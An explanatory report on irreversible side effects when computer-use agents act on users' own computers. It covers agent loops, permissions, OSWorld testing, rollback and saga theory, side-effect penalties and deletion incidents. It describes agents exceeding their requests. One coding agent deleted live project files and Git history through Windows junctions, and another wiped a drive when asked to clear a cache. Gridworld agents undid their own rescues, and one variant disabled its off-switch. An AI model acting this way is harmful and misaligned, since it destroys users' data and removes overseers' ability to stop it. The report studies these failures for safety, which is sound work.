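# Irreversible side effects and unpredictable background state when AI agents act on a user's real computer

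## How an agent operates a computer and how it is tested

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer by repeatedly reading the screen or a program's output and then issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an agent that works directly on the customer's own desktop, and it added the Windows app in April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control...* (2026). Such an agent can delete files, send messages and change accounts. Some of its actions will have side effects, meaning changes that the user's task did not call for. Some effects will be irreversible, meaning that the user has no acceptable way to undo them.

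Researchers mostly test agents from a restored start, meaning that they rebuild the machine's starting state from the same saved copy and with the same setup steps before every attempt. People's own computers aren't reset this way, which raises two questions. Which of an agent's effects can't be undone? And how well does a score earned from a restored start predict what the agent will do on a computer someone has used for years?

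### The loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy the Downloads folder and email a colleague a report of what it moved. A program called the harness passes text and images to the model and carries out the actions the model returns. OpenAI's developer guide to computer use divides this exchange into three steps: send the task, execute the returned actions, and send back a screenshot. The harness then repeats the cycle. The model's first output may be only a request for a screenshot. After receiving an image of the desktop, the model locates the folder and returns something like "click 405 pixels across and 157 down, then type this", which the harness converts into mouse and keyboard input. The loop ends when the model returns no further actions or the harness reaches a step limit.

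A click in this scheme is a pair of coordinates and isn't tied to any particular button. A window may open or move during the observation-to-action gap, the time between the screenshot and the click. One of OpenAI's code samples guards against this by checking, immediately before it clicks, that the intended control is still at those coordinates. The conversation with the model is also separate from the state of the machine. OpenAI warns developers that continuing an earlier conversation does not restore a browser session, a login or a program's variables. For damage, it matters more that rewinding the conversation to before a mistake does not undo the mistake's changes to the disk.

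The agent can also do the same tidying through the command line, where it sends instructions as text and reads text back. One command lists the folder, and another moves every PDF in it. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), an open-source agent project at Alibaba, lists four ways for an agent to operate a computer: the screen, the accessibility tree (a structured list of a window's buttons and fields, which operating systems maintain for screen readers), the command line, and the programming interfaces of outside services. Newer agents combine them. OpenAI now recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs to operate the interface instead of returning lists of single actions. Zhou and colleagues explain that a program can loop over files and test conditions as it runs, whereas a model that returns a list has to choose every action before it sees the effect of the first.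 However, a program also does more before the model can check the results. If a loop has the wrong rule for what counts as an old invoice, it may move all four hundred invoices before the model reads any output.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, argue that the command line gives an agent cleaner feedback than the screen, because each command returns an exit code, a number that signals success or failure. They also argue that command-line actions are far more consequential. Graphical programs often show a dialog box before a deletion, while the command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. Their position paper reports no measurements, but the tidying task offers a small example in support. A file manager normally shows a warning before it replaces a file of the same name, and the standard Unix move command by default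 does not. A dialog box helps only if the agent takes it seriously, and Wang and colleagues list treating "Confirm Delete" exactly like "Next" among the failures of screen-based agents.

Researchers often model the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. In the version that *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses to test computer-use agents, the computer is in some state *s*, the agent receives a partial observation *o* of it and picks an action *a*, and a transition function T: S × A → S gives the next state. The observation is partial because the state includes every file, process and open connection, while a screenshot shows only the windows on top. Since the function's only inputs are the state and the agent's action, anything else that changes the computer, such as an update or the user's own typing, has to be included in *s*, mostly where the agent can't see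 it.

### What a used computer holds

Background state is everything on or connected to the machine that affects the outcome and that the agent neither set nor necessarily sees. A fresh installation has little of it. A computer with years of use behind it has a great deal, and much of that bears even on a job as small as the Downloads folder:

- Years of files, many with similar names. The document that the user means may sit beside three drafts of it.
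- Links between folders. A symbolic link can make a folder from elsewhere on the disk appear inside Downloads, and a program that follows the link works on the originals.
- Logged-in accounts and stored credentials. The mail program will send a message without asking for a password. Other sessions will have expired, and the agent then needs the user before it can go on.
- Open windows and tabs, often overlapping. One of them may hold unsaved changes to a file that the agent is about to move.
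- Synchronisation programs, which copy each change to a cloud service and from there to the user's other devices. A file that the agent deletes from a synchronised folder disappears from the office laptop as well.
- Update programs and scheduled jobs, which replace software, lock files or restart the machine on a timetable of their own.
- The user, who may be working at the same time.

Synchronisation, updates and the user's own work keep changing the machine's state, so the same action can have a different result an hour later. The agent sees little of this unless it checks. Wang and colleagues point out that the command line does not show background processes and file locks by default. A screenshot of the whole desktop depends on how the windows are stacked. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an agent trying to inspect a shopping page in a background tab can get an unrelated login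 page instead. Zhou and colleagues describe the differences between test machines and real ones from their experience as engineers building software to run agents on users' computers, but they do not report how often each difference causes a failure.

### Whose permissions the agent has

An agent usually runs under the account of the person who started it, with that person's permissions. The operating system checks which account a program runs under, not whether a person or a model chose the command, so the agent can delete anything the user can.

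Anthropic tells customers in the help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications", a sandbox being an environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Instead, the user gets a permission prompt for each application and a list of blocked ones. Permission to use a mail program doesn't distinguish between drafting a message and sending it, and Anthropic adds that clicking a link in an approved mail program can open Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. In its general safety guidance, Anthropic asks for special caution with screen control because it bypasses the checks that control the product's other tools. Shell commands are better contained in this product, because Anthropic runs them in an isolated environment on its own servers, while clicks act directly on the user's machine. Whether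 commands are more dangerous than clicks, as Wang and colleagues propose, therefore depends on where each of them runs. Anthropic offers a simpler rule, that the harm from a mistake depends almost entirely on what the agent can read and what it may do.

An experimental Windows 11 feature, which the user has to switch on, gives an agent a separate standard account and its own desktop, so that Windows can grant it fewer permissions than the user has instead of letting it inherit them all (Microsoft, 2025). Windows Latest (2025) reported that access control lists, the system's records of who may open what, keep the agent from ever having more permissions than the user. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features*, the agent works in a second Windows session alongside the user's, which uses fewer resources than simulating a whole second computer.

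### Virtual machines, containers and snapshots

Most testers simulate a whole second computer, called a virtual machine. It runs in software and has its own operating system and a "disk" that is typically just a large file on the physical machine, the host. A container is a lighter alternative that gives a program a private set of files but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Xie and colleagues note that a virtual machine can run Windows or macOS as well as Linux because it has its own kernel, while a container is more limited in which operating systems it can run.

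A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine's disk, and sometimes of its memory, that testers can restore later. If the agent deletes the Downloads folder inside a virtual machine, restoring the snapshot brings the folder back. Later tests examine how fast and how complete such restores are, but a snapshot can restore only what it covers. In OpenAI's setup instructions, for example, a container discards its files when it stops, but screenshots that the developer saved on the host remain. Restoring a snapshot also cannot undo an external effect, which is a change outside the machine, such as an email sent to a colleague.

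Vendors recommend this kind of isolation to developers. OpenAI advises running the agent in an isolated browser or virtual machine and having a human confirm purchases, destructive changes and other actions that are hard to reverse. Microsoft lists a virtual machine or sandbox among the prerequisites for its computer-use tool and tells developers not to run the tool on machines with access to sensitive data. A product built to work with the user's own files and accounts cannot fully follow this advice.

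### OSWorld's procedure

OSWorld, the test that Xie and colleagues built, has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and a further 43 on Windows. Each task comes with a configuration file that names a snapshot, the files to fetch, the setup commands and the scoring function. A run goes like this:

1. The test software starts the virtual machine and reverts it to the named snapshot.
2. If the task needs files, the software downloads them to the host and copies them into the virtual machine.
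3. It runs any setup commands, for instance opening a presentation and turning to page five.
4. The agent acts. It receives screenshots, the accessibility tree or both, and it sends mouse and keyboard actions until it declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps (15 in the original experiments).
5. The software prepares the machine for inspection, for example by saving an open file. It then retrieves the evidence, perhaps a spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and the scoring function checks it against what the task demanded.

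The agent gets a score between 0 and 1 based on the computer's final state, regardless of how the agent reached it. If a task is impossible, the agent earns credit by saying so.

The fetching and the setup commands let a task begin partway through someone's work, with a program already open or just after a crash. Xie and colleagues reason that people often want help at such moments, which a freshly started desktop would miss. Scripts build the starting state of each task on top of a more general snapshot, because a separate snapshot for each of OSWorld's 302 distinct starting states would take up gigabytes and store a lot of irrelevant hardware state. This saves storage, but a restored start is only as uniform as the scripts and downloads behind it, and a handful of commands has to stand in for a real user's partly finished work. Where a task depends on live information, such as the number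 of citations a paper has, the scoring function looks up the current value when the run ends.

Under this procedure, the tidying task would use a Downloads folder filled by the task's author and a mail account belonging to an invented person. In tasks that ask for a new email, the only irreversible step is sending it, and the scoring function reads the message in the composing window before that happens, so the email is never sent.

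The scoring function checks the final state for what the task asked for, so it can miss other changes the agent made. An agent that sorted the folder correctly but also emptied the recycle bin would normally get full marks, and the next restore would erase the evidence. Xie and colleagues used a virtual machine to protect the host computer, but they acknowledge that their scoring pays little attention to unnecessary damage and that they found no efficient way to detect latent side effects.

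XLANG Lab's successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), closes some of this gap, though each task still starts from a restored state. Its 108 tasks are much longer, and each opens on a workspace with consistent files, tabs, accounts and old messages built around one fictional user. The team hosts its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, because live sites change their layout, block automated visitors and accumulate histories that testers can't reproduce. An agent can therefore send a message or submit a claim to a service whose contents the testers control. A simulated user answers the agent's questions from a limited set of facts. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a setup with a virtual machine packaged for the container software Docker, in which Qwen3.7-Plus served as both the agent and the simulated user and was also used in the evaluator. Scoring is still based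 on the final state, now with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, and a subset of tasks has separate checks for side effects.

*OSWorld 2.0* also lets the machine change during a run. In ten of the tasks, new emails or chat messages can arrive while the agent works, and in six the interface keeps moving between the agent's observation and its action. The designers choose messages relevant to the task to test whether the agent notices them and revises its plan. They do not describe a system update that restarts the machine halfway through for reasons unrelated to the task.

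## Theory: which effects can be undone

Let m be the state of the machine, including its disk, memory and running programs, and let e be the state of everything outside it that the task touches, such as mail servers, bank records and what a colleague has read. Before the agent starts, the total state is (m, e). The agent's actions, the user's own work and the passage of time change it to (m′, e′). If the user then restores a snapshot from before the run, m′ returns to m but e′ stays as it is, so the total state becomes (m, e′).

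This combination has usually never existed before, and sometimes normal use could never have produced it. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes the same problem among programs that exchange messages and recover from crashes by returning to saved states. If one program sends a message and then rolls back to a point before it sent it, the receiver holds a message that the sender has no record of sending. The remedy is to roll back the receiver too, and then any program that received messages from it, which in bad cases returns the whole system to its starting state. An agent often can't rely on this remedy because its messages go to people or company servers that won't roll back.

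If the user restores the snapshot after the agent has sent the email from the tidying task, the colleague still has a report of moves that, on the restored machine, never took place. If the mail program stores sent messages only on the local disk, the machine has no record of the email either, and an agent that starts again from there may well send a second one. Mail that was waiting in the outbox when the user took the snapshot will also go out again. Some mail programs download incoming messages and then delete them from the server, so a restore loses whatever arrived after the snapshot. Elnozahy and colleagues also warn that the outside world may be unable to repeat its input, so a system has to save each input before acting on it.

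An expired login is usually less serious. Websites give the browser a token that proves the user has logged in, and many of them replace it from time to time and reject the old one. Restoring Monday's snapshot on Thursday brings back Monday's token, which these sites may reject, so the user has to log in again. A restore is more serious when it brings back a token that should have stopped working. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after a restore. A server that checks only the token's signature and keeps no list of used tokens will accept such a token twice.

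Restoring a whole machine can fail to recover a file deleted from a synchronised folder, even when restoring the file alone would work. Suppose the agent deletes a contract and the deletion reaches the cloud. A typical synchronisation program keeps a database on the machine that records which cloud changes it has already applied. Restoring the whole machine brings back the contract, but it also brings back an old database with no record of the deletion. When the program next connects, it downloads the deletion and applies it again. Restoring only the contract from a backup tends to work better, because the program then finds a file that its database doesn't list and uploads it as new. Products differ in how they handle such conflicts, so a careful user would disconnect from the network first and copy the contract somewhere else.

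Going back from m′ to m also discards everything the user did since the snapshot, along with the agent's damage. If the agent's log was on the same disk, it is lost too. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's external commitments must stay traceable to the internal records that authorised them. After a restore, the email is still in the colleague's inbox, but the record of why the agent sent it may be gone. The log should therefore be stored where the restore doesn't affect it.

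### Three classes of effect

Whether a copy exists matters more to what the user can get back than whether the change falls in m or e. If there is no copy, what matters is whether some later action can make up for the change. An online document lies outside the machine, but the user can retrieve yesterday's text if the service keeps old versions. A private encryption key may exist only on the machine's disk, and if the agent deletes it and nobody has a copy, the user can't recover it.

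| Class | Examples | What repair requires | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable from a copy | A deleted file with a backup, a changed setting, an online document with old versions | The copy, and someone who notices before the copy expires | Loss of any work newer than the copy |
| Can only be compensated | A payment, a cancelled booking, an email with wrong figures | A further action such as a refund or correction, often with another party's consent | Fees, delay, and a record of both the mistake and the repair |
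| Permanent | A disclosed secret, the only copy of a file once its contents are gone | Nothing available is enough | The effect itself |

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, makes a similar distinction for database systems, sorting actions into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing a temporary file, don't need to be undone. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, are ones the system can and must undo if the job fails. Real actions, such as those involving cash dispensers and airplane wings, can't be undone. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, Gray explained that a word processor can undo edits because it keeps a journal of old values, but a journal can't undo drilling a hole in a piece of metal. One can still compensate for a real action. Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM*, suggests "debit quantity on hand and send apologies" as a possible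 compensation for firing a missile.

Gray's category of real actions is too broad for a user deciding what to let an agent do. A mistaken hotel booking and a leaked medical record are both real actions in his sense. Cancelling the booking puts almost everything right, but people who have read the record can't be made to forget it. Permanent effects are always irreversible, and compensable ones count as irreversible when too much of the harm remains after the repair. An effect's class also depends on circumstances. If the agent posts a password in a public chat, the user can make the disclosure harmless by changing the password before anyone uses it, but a date of birth can't be changed. A file deletion is restorable until the file's last backup expires, and then it becomes permanent.

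### What deletion does to a file

Moving a file to the recycle bin can be undone because the file's contents stay where they were on the disk. Windows renames the file into a hidden folder on the same disk and writes a small companion file with the original location and the time of deletion. Restoring the file is another rename. macOS and the common Linux desktops do much the same. Windows normally skips the bin for files on network drives and for files that exceed the bin's size limit, and files can't be restored from the bin once someone has emptied it.

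Commands generally delete files without moving them to the recycle bin. This is true of `rm` on Linux and macOS, `del` on Windows and Python's standard delete functions. On Linux, `rm` removes the file's name from its folder and lowers a count of how many names the file has. When the count reaches zero and no running program has the file open, the file system marks the file's blocks, the numbered units of disk space that held its contents, as free. If the agent deletes a video while it is playing, the user can therefore still copy it until the player closes the file. Accidental overwriting has the same result as deletion. If the agent moves `report.pdf` into a folder that already has a `report.pdf`, the old file loses its name, its blocks become free, and the recycle bin has no entry for it.

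On a hard disk with spinning platters, a block marked as free keeps its old contents until some program writes new data over them, so recovery software can often read them if it can find them. NTFS, the usual Windows file system, keeps its record of where a deleted file's pieces were until it reuses that record for another file. Linux's ext4 clears these locations on deletion, which can force the software to search the whole disk for patterns typical of a PDF or a photograph. This search recovers files without their names and works poorly on files stored in scattered pieces.

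Meanwhile, the computer keeps writing browser caches, logs, updates and the agent's own output to disk, and any of these writes may overwrite the freed blocks. The usual advice is therefore to stop using the disk at once. An agent that downloads a recovery tool onto the same disk may destroy the file it is trying to save.

On a solid-state drive, which most current laptops have, even a prompt attempt to recover a deleted file often fails. Flash memory can't overwrite data in place, so the drive's controller writes new data to an empty page, erases old pages later in large batches, and keeps a table of which physical page holds each numbered block. The controller doesn't interpret the file system's list of free blocks, so on its own it would keep preserving and copying the contents of deleted files. To prevent this, the operating system uses the TRIM command to send the drive a list of the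 blocks it no longer needs. The controller drops them from its table, and on many drives any later attempt to read those blocks returns zeros, even if the old charge stays in the flash cells until the next batch erasure. Recovery software also gets zeros because it reads through the controller. A specialist laboratory can sometimes read the chips directly, but if the drive was encrypted, the result is useless without the key.

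How long the user has to recover a deleted file depends on when the system sends the trim command. Windows normally sends it shortly after the deletion. Ubuntu sends it weekly by default, so a file the agent deletes just after the weekly job runs may stay recoverable for several days if nothing overwrites it. Some external drives never receive the command because the USB adapter doesn't pass it on. Taking a snapshot beforehand is much safer than relying on any of these delays. The snapshot keeps its own reference to the old blocks, so deleting the file doesn't free them and the system doesn't trim them.

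### Holding output back

Restoring a saved state can't undo effects on the outside world, so one answer is to delay the agent's outside actions until nobody will want to restore. Crash-recovery researchers call this difficulty the output commit problem. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has given a customer. They say that before a system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sent the output, whatever fails afterwards.

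The programs in their survey meet the rule with checkpoints (saved states) and logs. Each program saves a checkpoint now and then and logs every unpredictable event in between, such as an arriving message. After a crash, it restores the checkpoint and replays the log in the original order, which returns it to a state consistent with whatever it had already sent. The cautious version writes each log entry to disk before anyone else can see the effects of that event, which makes recovery simple but slows normal operation. The patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* describes a faster design in which programs compute and exchange internal messages without waiting for the log. Each message carries a list of the earlier messages it depends on, and the system holds back only output to external devices until every message that output depends on is in the log.

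Both designs assume that a program with the same starting state and inputs will do the same thing again. Zheng and colleagues point out that language models violate this assumption. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, rounding differences can change the text a model produces. A restored agent may therefore phrase its request differently, and the server will treat it as new, which can result in a duplicate payment. Logging the model's outputs as further unpredictable events would make exact replay possible, but it wouldn't help a user who restored the machine because those outputs were wrong.

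After a crash, engineers want the program to reach the same state again, and a log on disk is enough to guarantee that it can. A user whose agent has made a mistake wants a different state, so output is safe to release only once nobody will want to undo the work behind it. No log can guarantee that, so somebody has to check the work first. OpenAI's advice to have a human confirm purchases and destructive changes is an output commit rule in which a person does the checking.

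The rule causes little trouble in the tidying task. The agent leaves its report among the drafts, and the email goes out only after the user has looked at the folder. An "undo send" button relies on the same principle, since the mail program delays the message for some seconds and never has to recall it. Many tasks, though, need an answer from outside before they can continue. To book a flight, an agent may have to request a login code, read the code from an email, reserve a seat and then pay. If it held back all output until the user had approved the finished job, it would never receive the login code. Such a task has several points after which a restore no longer undoes everything, and a designer can at best keep them few and late.

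### Sagas: planning the repair in advance

When output can't wait, a designer can prepare a way to compensate for it beforehand. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed this for long database jobs, which hold records so long that they delay many shorter jobs. They split a long job into smaller transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. The designer also supplies compensating transactions, with Cᵢ compensating for Tᵢ. If the job fails after step three, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, so the full sequence is T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁. The database system guarantees that either the whole job finishes or the compensations run for every completed step.

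Suppose an agent arranges a client visit. It reserves a hotel room (T₁), buys a train ticket (T₂), emails the client an arrival time (T₃), and then finds that no meeting room is free. It compensates by sending the client a correction, getting a refund for the ticket and cancelling the hotel room. The world is then in a state that the user can accept, but it hasn't returned to e, because the user has lost a refund fee and the client has two emails. Order also matters, since the agent would have needed no compensation if it had looked for a meeting room first and written to the client last.

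Because each step takes effect at once, other people can act on it before the agent compensates for it. The client may already have moved another appointment. On a shared drive, a colleague may have edited an invoice after the agent moved it, and moving the invoice back shouldn't discard the edit. A compensation therefore has to start from the present state, whereas restoring a snapshot overwrites it. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz describe compensations ranging from ordinary undo to repairs written for one application. The survey *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* found many competing formalisms and no accepted standard theory.

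The guarantee also needs compensations that work. *ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992) formalizes sagas and includes a dependency under which one transaction must take effect if another fails, with compensation given as a use for it. A database can come close to enforcing this for its own records, but nobody can enforce it when the compensation is a refund that an airline refuses to give.

For a computer-use agent, the larger obstacle is that the agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody has written C₁ to Cₙ in advance. A developer could write one compensation for each tool, but some compensations need information that exists only before the action. If a loop moves four hundred invoices into one folder, putting them back requires a list of their original locations. An agent that writes this list before starting the loop makes the move tedious to reverse, but reversible.

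### Penalising side effects

Copies and compensations deal with damage after it has happened. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, have tried to make the agent avoid the damage in the first place, without anyone listing everything it must not touch. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, mention an agent that should remove a computer virus without unnecessarily deleting files. They subtract a penalty from the task's reward at every step:

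total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They use a penalty because a flat ban on irreversible actions would also forbid intended ones, such as sending an email. With a penalty, a large enough reward can justify an irreversible step.

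Their measure d is relative reachability. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x: it equals 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks by a factor γ for every step the agent needs, and is 0 if it can't get there at all. (If the route depends on chance, R is the expected value under the best policy.) The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y in the set of states S:

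RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this with attainable utility preservation. In place of states that the agent could reach, they use a set of auxiliary goals that it could pursue. For each auxiliary reward function Rᵢ, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward that the agent could collect under Rᵢ if it took action a now and acted optimally afterwards. With ∅ for doing nothing:

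penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division makes the penalty independent of the auxiliary rewards' units, and λ has the same role as β. Turner and colleagues reason that spilled paint or broken equipment interferes with many goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it.

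For example, suppose a file can be in its folder, in the recycle bin or gone. One action moves it between the folder and the bin, another deletes it from either place, and no action restores it once it's gone. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities of the three states, in that order, are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 from the folder, 0.9, 1 and 0.9 from the bin, and 0, 0 and 1 once the file is gone. For attainable utility, suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the file in its folder. Doing nothing then has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, moving the file to the bin and restoring it at once has a value of 9.1, and deleting it has a value of 1.

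| Action | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the bin | (0.1 + 0 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.03 | 0.9/10 = 0.09 |
| Delete | (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.63 | 9/10 = 0.90 |

If the task gives a reward of 1 for an empty folder, an agent without a penalty has no reason to prefer the bin to permanent deletion. With β = 1, it gets 0.97 for using the bin and 0.37 for deleting, and with λ = 1, it gets 0.91 and 0.10. Either penalty makes the bin the better choice without anyone having to tell the agent that deletion is bad.

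Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to fix an older measure, which gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. But relative reachability has a similar weakness when an agent deletes several files. In this example, with γ set to 1 for simplicity, deleting k files makes a share 1 − (1/3)ᵏ of all states unreachable. That is 0.67 for one file, 0.89 for two and 0.96 for three, so the penalty for three files is nearly as large as the penalty for four hundred. The attainable utility penalty grows in proportion to the number of deleted files if each file has its own auxiliary goal. But the scaling then divides it by the total over all files, so losing one file in a folder of four hundred gives a penalty of about 0.002. Neither formula accounts for which files the user cares about. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by importance,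 perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

Penalties also depend on what the state includes. Disclosing a secret leaves the file that contains it unchanged, so the disclosure counts as a loss of reachability only if the state records who knows what.

### What to compare the present with

The choice of the baseline s′ matters as much as the formula. The obvious choice is the starting state, which works when only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise, Turner and colleagues note, it penalises even the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, whose meal is an irreversible change. Agents with either of the two penalties above and a starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt, although it had nothing to do with their task. The desktop equivalent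 is an agent that pauses a software update, or stops the user from emptying the recycle bin, because both would change the machine from its starting state.

The inaction baseline is meant to remove this incentive by comparing the present state of the world with the state it would now be in if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gains nothing by interfering.

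But this comparison can reward an agent for undoing its own success. In another of Krakovna's simulations, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it breaks. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a desktop agent asked to rescue a file from a folder that a cleanup job empties at midnight might copy the file out, report success, and move the copy back before midnight.

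Turner and colleagues avoid this with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once. However, this comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent schedules a job to delete a folder at midnight, the folder is still intact one step later. When the job runs, the folder would be deleted even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the baseline already includes the deletion. Delayed effects can be caught by simulating forward from the state after the action and the state after doing nothing, with the agent taking no further action in either simulation, and comparing the futures. Turner and colleagues compare them at one later moment, and Krakovna and colleagues use a discounted sum over all later moments.

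Turner and colleagues tested the options in five gridworlds, which are small grid-based simulations, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The full method got the best outcome in all five. When the baseline was the starting state instead, the agent blocked a moving pallet, and when it was plain inaction, the agent put the vase back. A variant that penalised losses of ability but not gains disabled its off-switch, because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce what an agent can do. The variant that learned without a model of the world failed only the off-switch test, where the effect is delayed.

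The stepwise baseline also discourages agents from repairing their own damage. Once the agent has put the wrong file in the bin, the baseline includes that mistake, so restoring the file counts as a new deviation. In the three-state example, the penalty for restoring the file is 0.9 before scaling, the same as for the mistake. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) therefore distinguishes cases where undoing one's own effects is desirable from cases where it isn't. The formula treats putting the vase back on the belt the same as putting the file back in its folder, so telling the two apart requires knowing what the user wants.

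### Doing nothing on a live desktop

In these experiments, the simulator could compute exactly what would have happened without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of inaction. They say their exact measure is intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld, since it requires the reachability between every pair of states. A one-terabyte disk alone stores about 8 × 10¹² bits, so it has about 2^(8 × 10¹²) possible contents. The formulas also assume that the whole state is known, but an agent on a real computer sees only the top windows on the screen.

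One could estimate an agent's effects by cloning the computer just before the agent starts, letting the clone run without an agent, and comparing the two disks an hour later. This works tolerably for m, but nobody can clone e. If both machines connect to the same mail account, one may mark messages as read or delete them from the server before the other fetches them. If the clone stays offline, it doesn't receive the mail and updates that would have arrived anyway, so they are wrongly counted as the agent's effects. The user adds further differences by typing on only one of the machines and reacting to what the agent does there. Even without a user, two clones diverge because programs write logs and run background jobs at slightly different moments. Running two idle clones would at least show how much of the difference arises without any agent.

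The published replies mostly rely on approximation. Krakovna and colleagues propose computing reachability for a set of representative states instead of all of them. Turner and colleagues' method needs only estimates for each auxiliary goal, which an agent can learn from experience, and as few as five random goals were enough in their gridworlds. They speculate that a small sample of goals related to the task would be enough when the agent sees only part of the state. For a desktop, these might be "the user can still open last year's tax return" and "the backup still runs". *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the learned estimates with scores from separate evaluators, such as smaller language models, which rate each proposed action against a cautious default such as doing nothing. This removes the need to simulate the idle machine, but it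 requires trusting the evaluators to foresee what the action would change.

Doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the agent stops steering, the car crashes, so spilled coffee counts as no harm when compared with doing nothing. Similarly, if an agent switches off the backup program to move a large folder and then stops, the machine is left without backups. A better default would be to finish the current step and turn back on whatever the agent switched off, but somebody has to define that default for each kind of task.

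A user can learn from the theory that a trimmed block is lost and that no restore can undo a sent email, but not how often agents delete files that nobody asked them to delete, or how many of those files had a backup. Those rates depend on the particular agent and the user's computer, so they can be measured only from records of actual use or by experiment.

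## Incident reports and usage logs

Most public evidence of agents destroying data on people's own computers comes from posts by the people who lost the data. A good post includes the user's request, the command the agent ran and sometimes a log, which is enough to reconstruct roughly what happened. Nearly all the well-described losses from 2025 and 2026 are deletions by coding agents, which work mainly through the command line. In several, the user had asked for something that sounds harmless, such as a backup, and the agent added the deletion on its own.

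### A script that followed junctions

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on Windows in 103 seconds. The fullest account is *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), on a Russian security news site. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, or second copy, of the project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the job as rebuilding a testing environment for software that analyses historical stock-options data, so the mirror was presumably that environment. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, and the agent wrote a replacement that would delete the old copy.

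The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere. If `C:\mirror\data` is a junction to `C:\project\data`, deleting `C:\mirror\data\prices.csv` also deletes the project's `prices.csv`, because both paths lead to the same file. Removing the junction itself deletes only the link. A safe script therefore checks each folder for the marker that Windows puts on junctions and removes the marked ones without going inside. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script left the junctions in place and emptied the folders they led to.

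The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror, so about 87% of the deleted files were from the live project. A trial run that printed the true location of every file before deleting any would have exposed the problem.

The deletions also reached `.git`, the hidden folder where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history. Git lets a developer undo a bad edit by returning to an earlier saved version, but the history is stored inside the project folder, so deleting that folder destroys it unless someone has also sent a copy to a server. The developer admitted having no current remote copy, and SC Media UK reported that the history was unrecoverable. The script had already finished when the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something.

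### A cache, a backup and a folder named "~"

In late 2025, Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted the contents of a whole drive belonging to Tassos M, a Greek photographer who knows only a little programming, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). He was using the agent to build a program that sorts photos by rating. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, he had asked it to clear the project's cache, a store of temporary files that a program can recreate. The agent's command targeted the root of drive D:, the top-level folder that contains everything else. The command included the `/q` option, which suppresses the confirmation question, as a reply to *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, a similar complaint on the forum of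 the coding agent Cursor, explains. TechRadar blames this option for ruling out recovery, but Windows' folder-deletion command skips the recycle bin with or without it.

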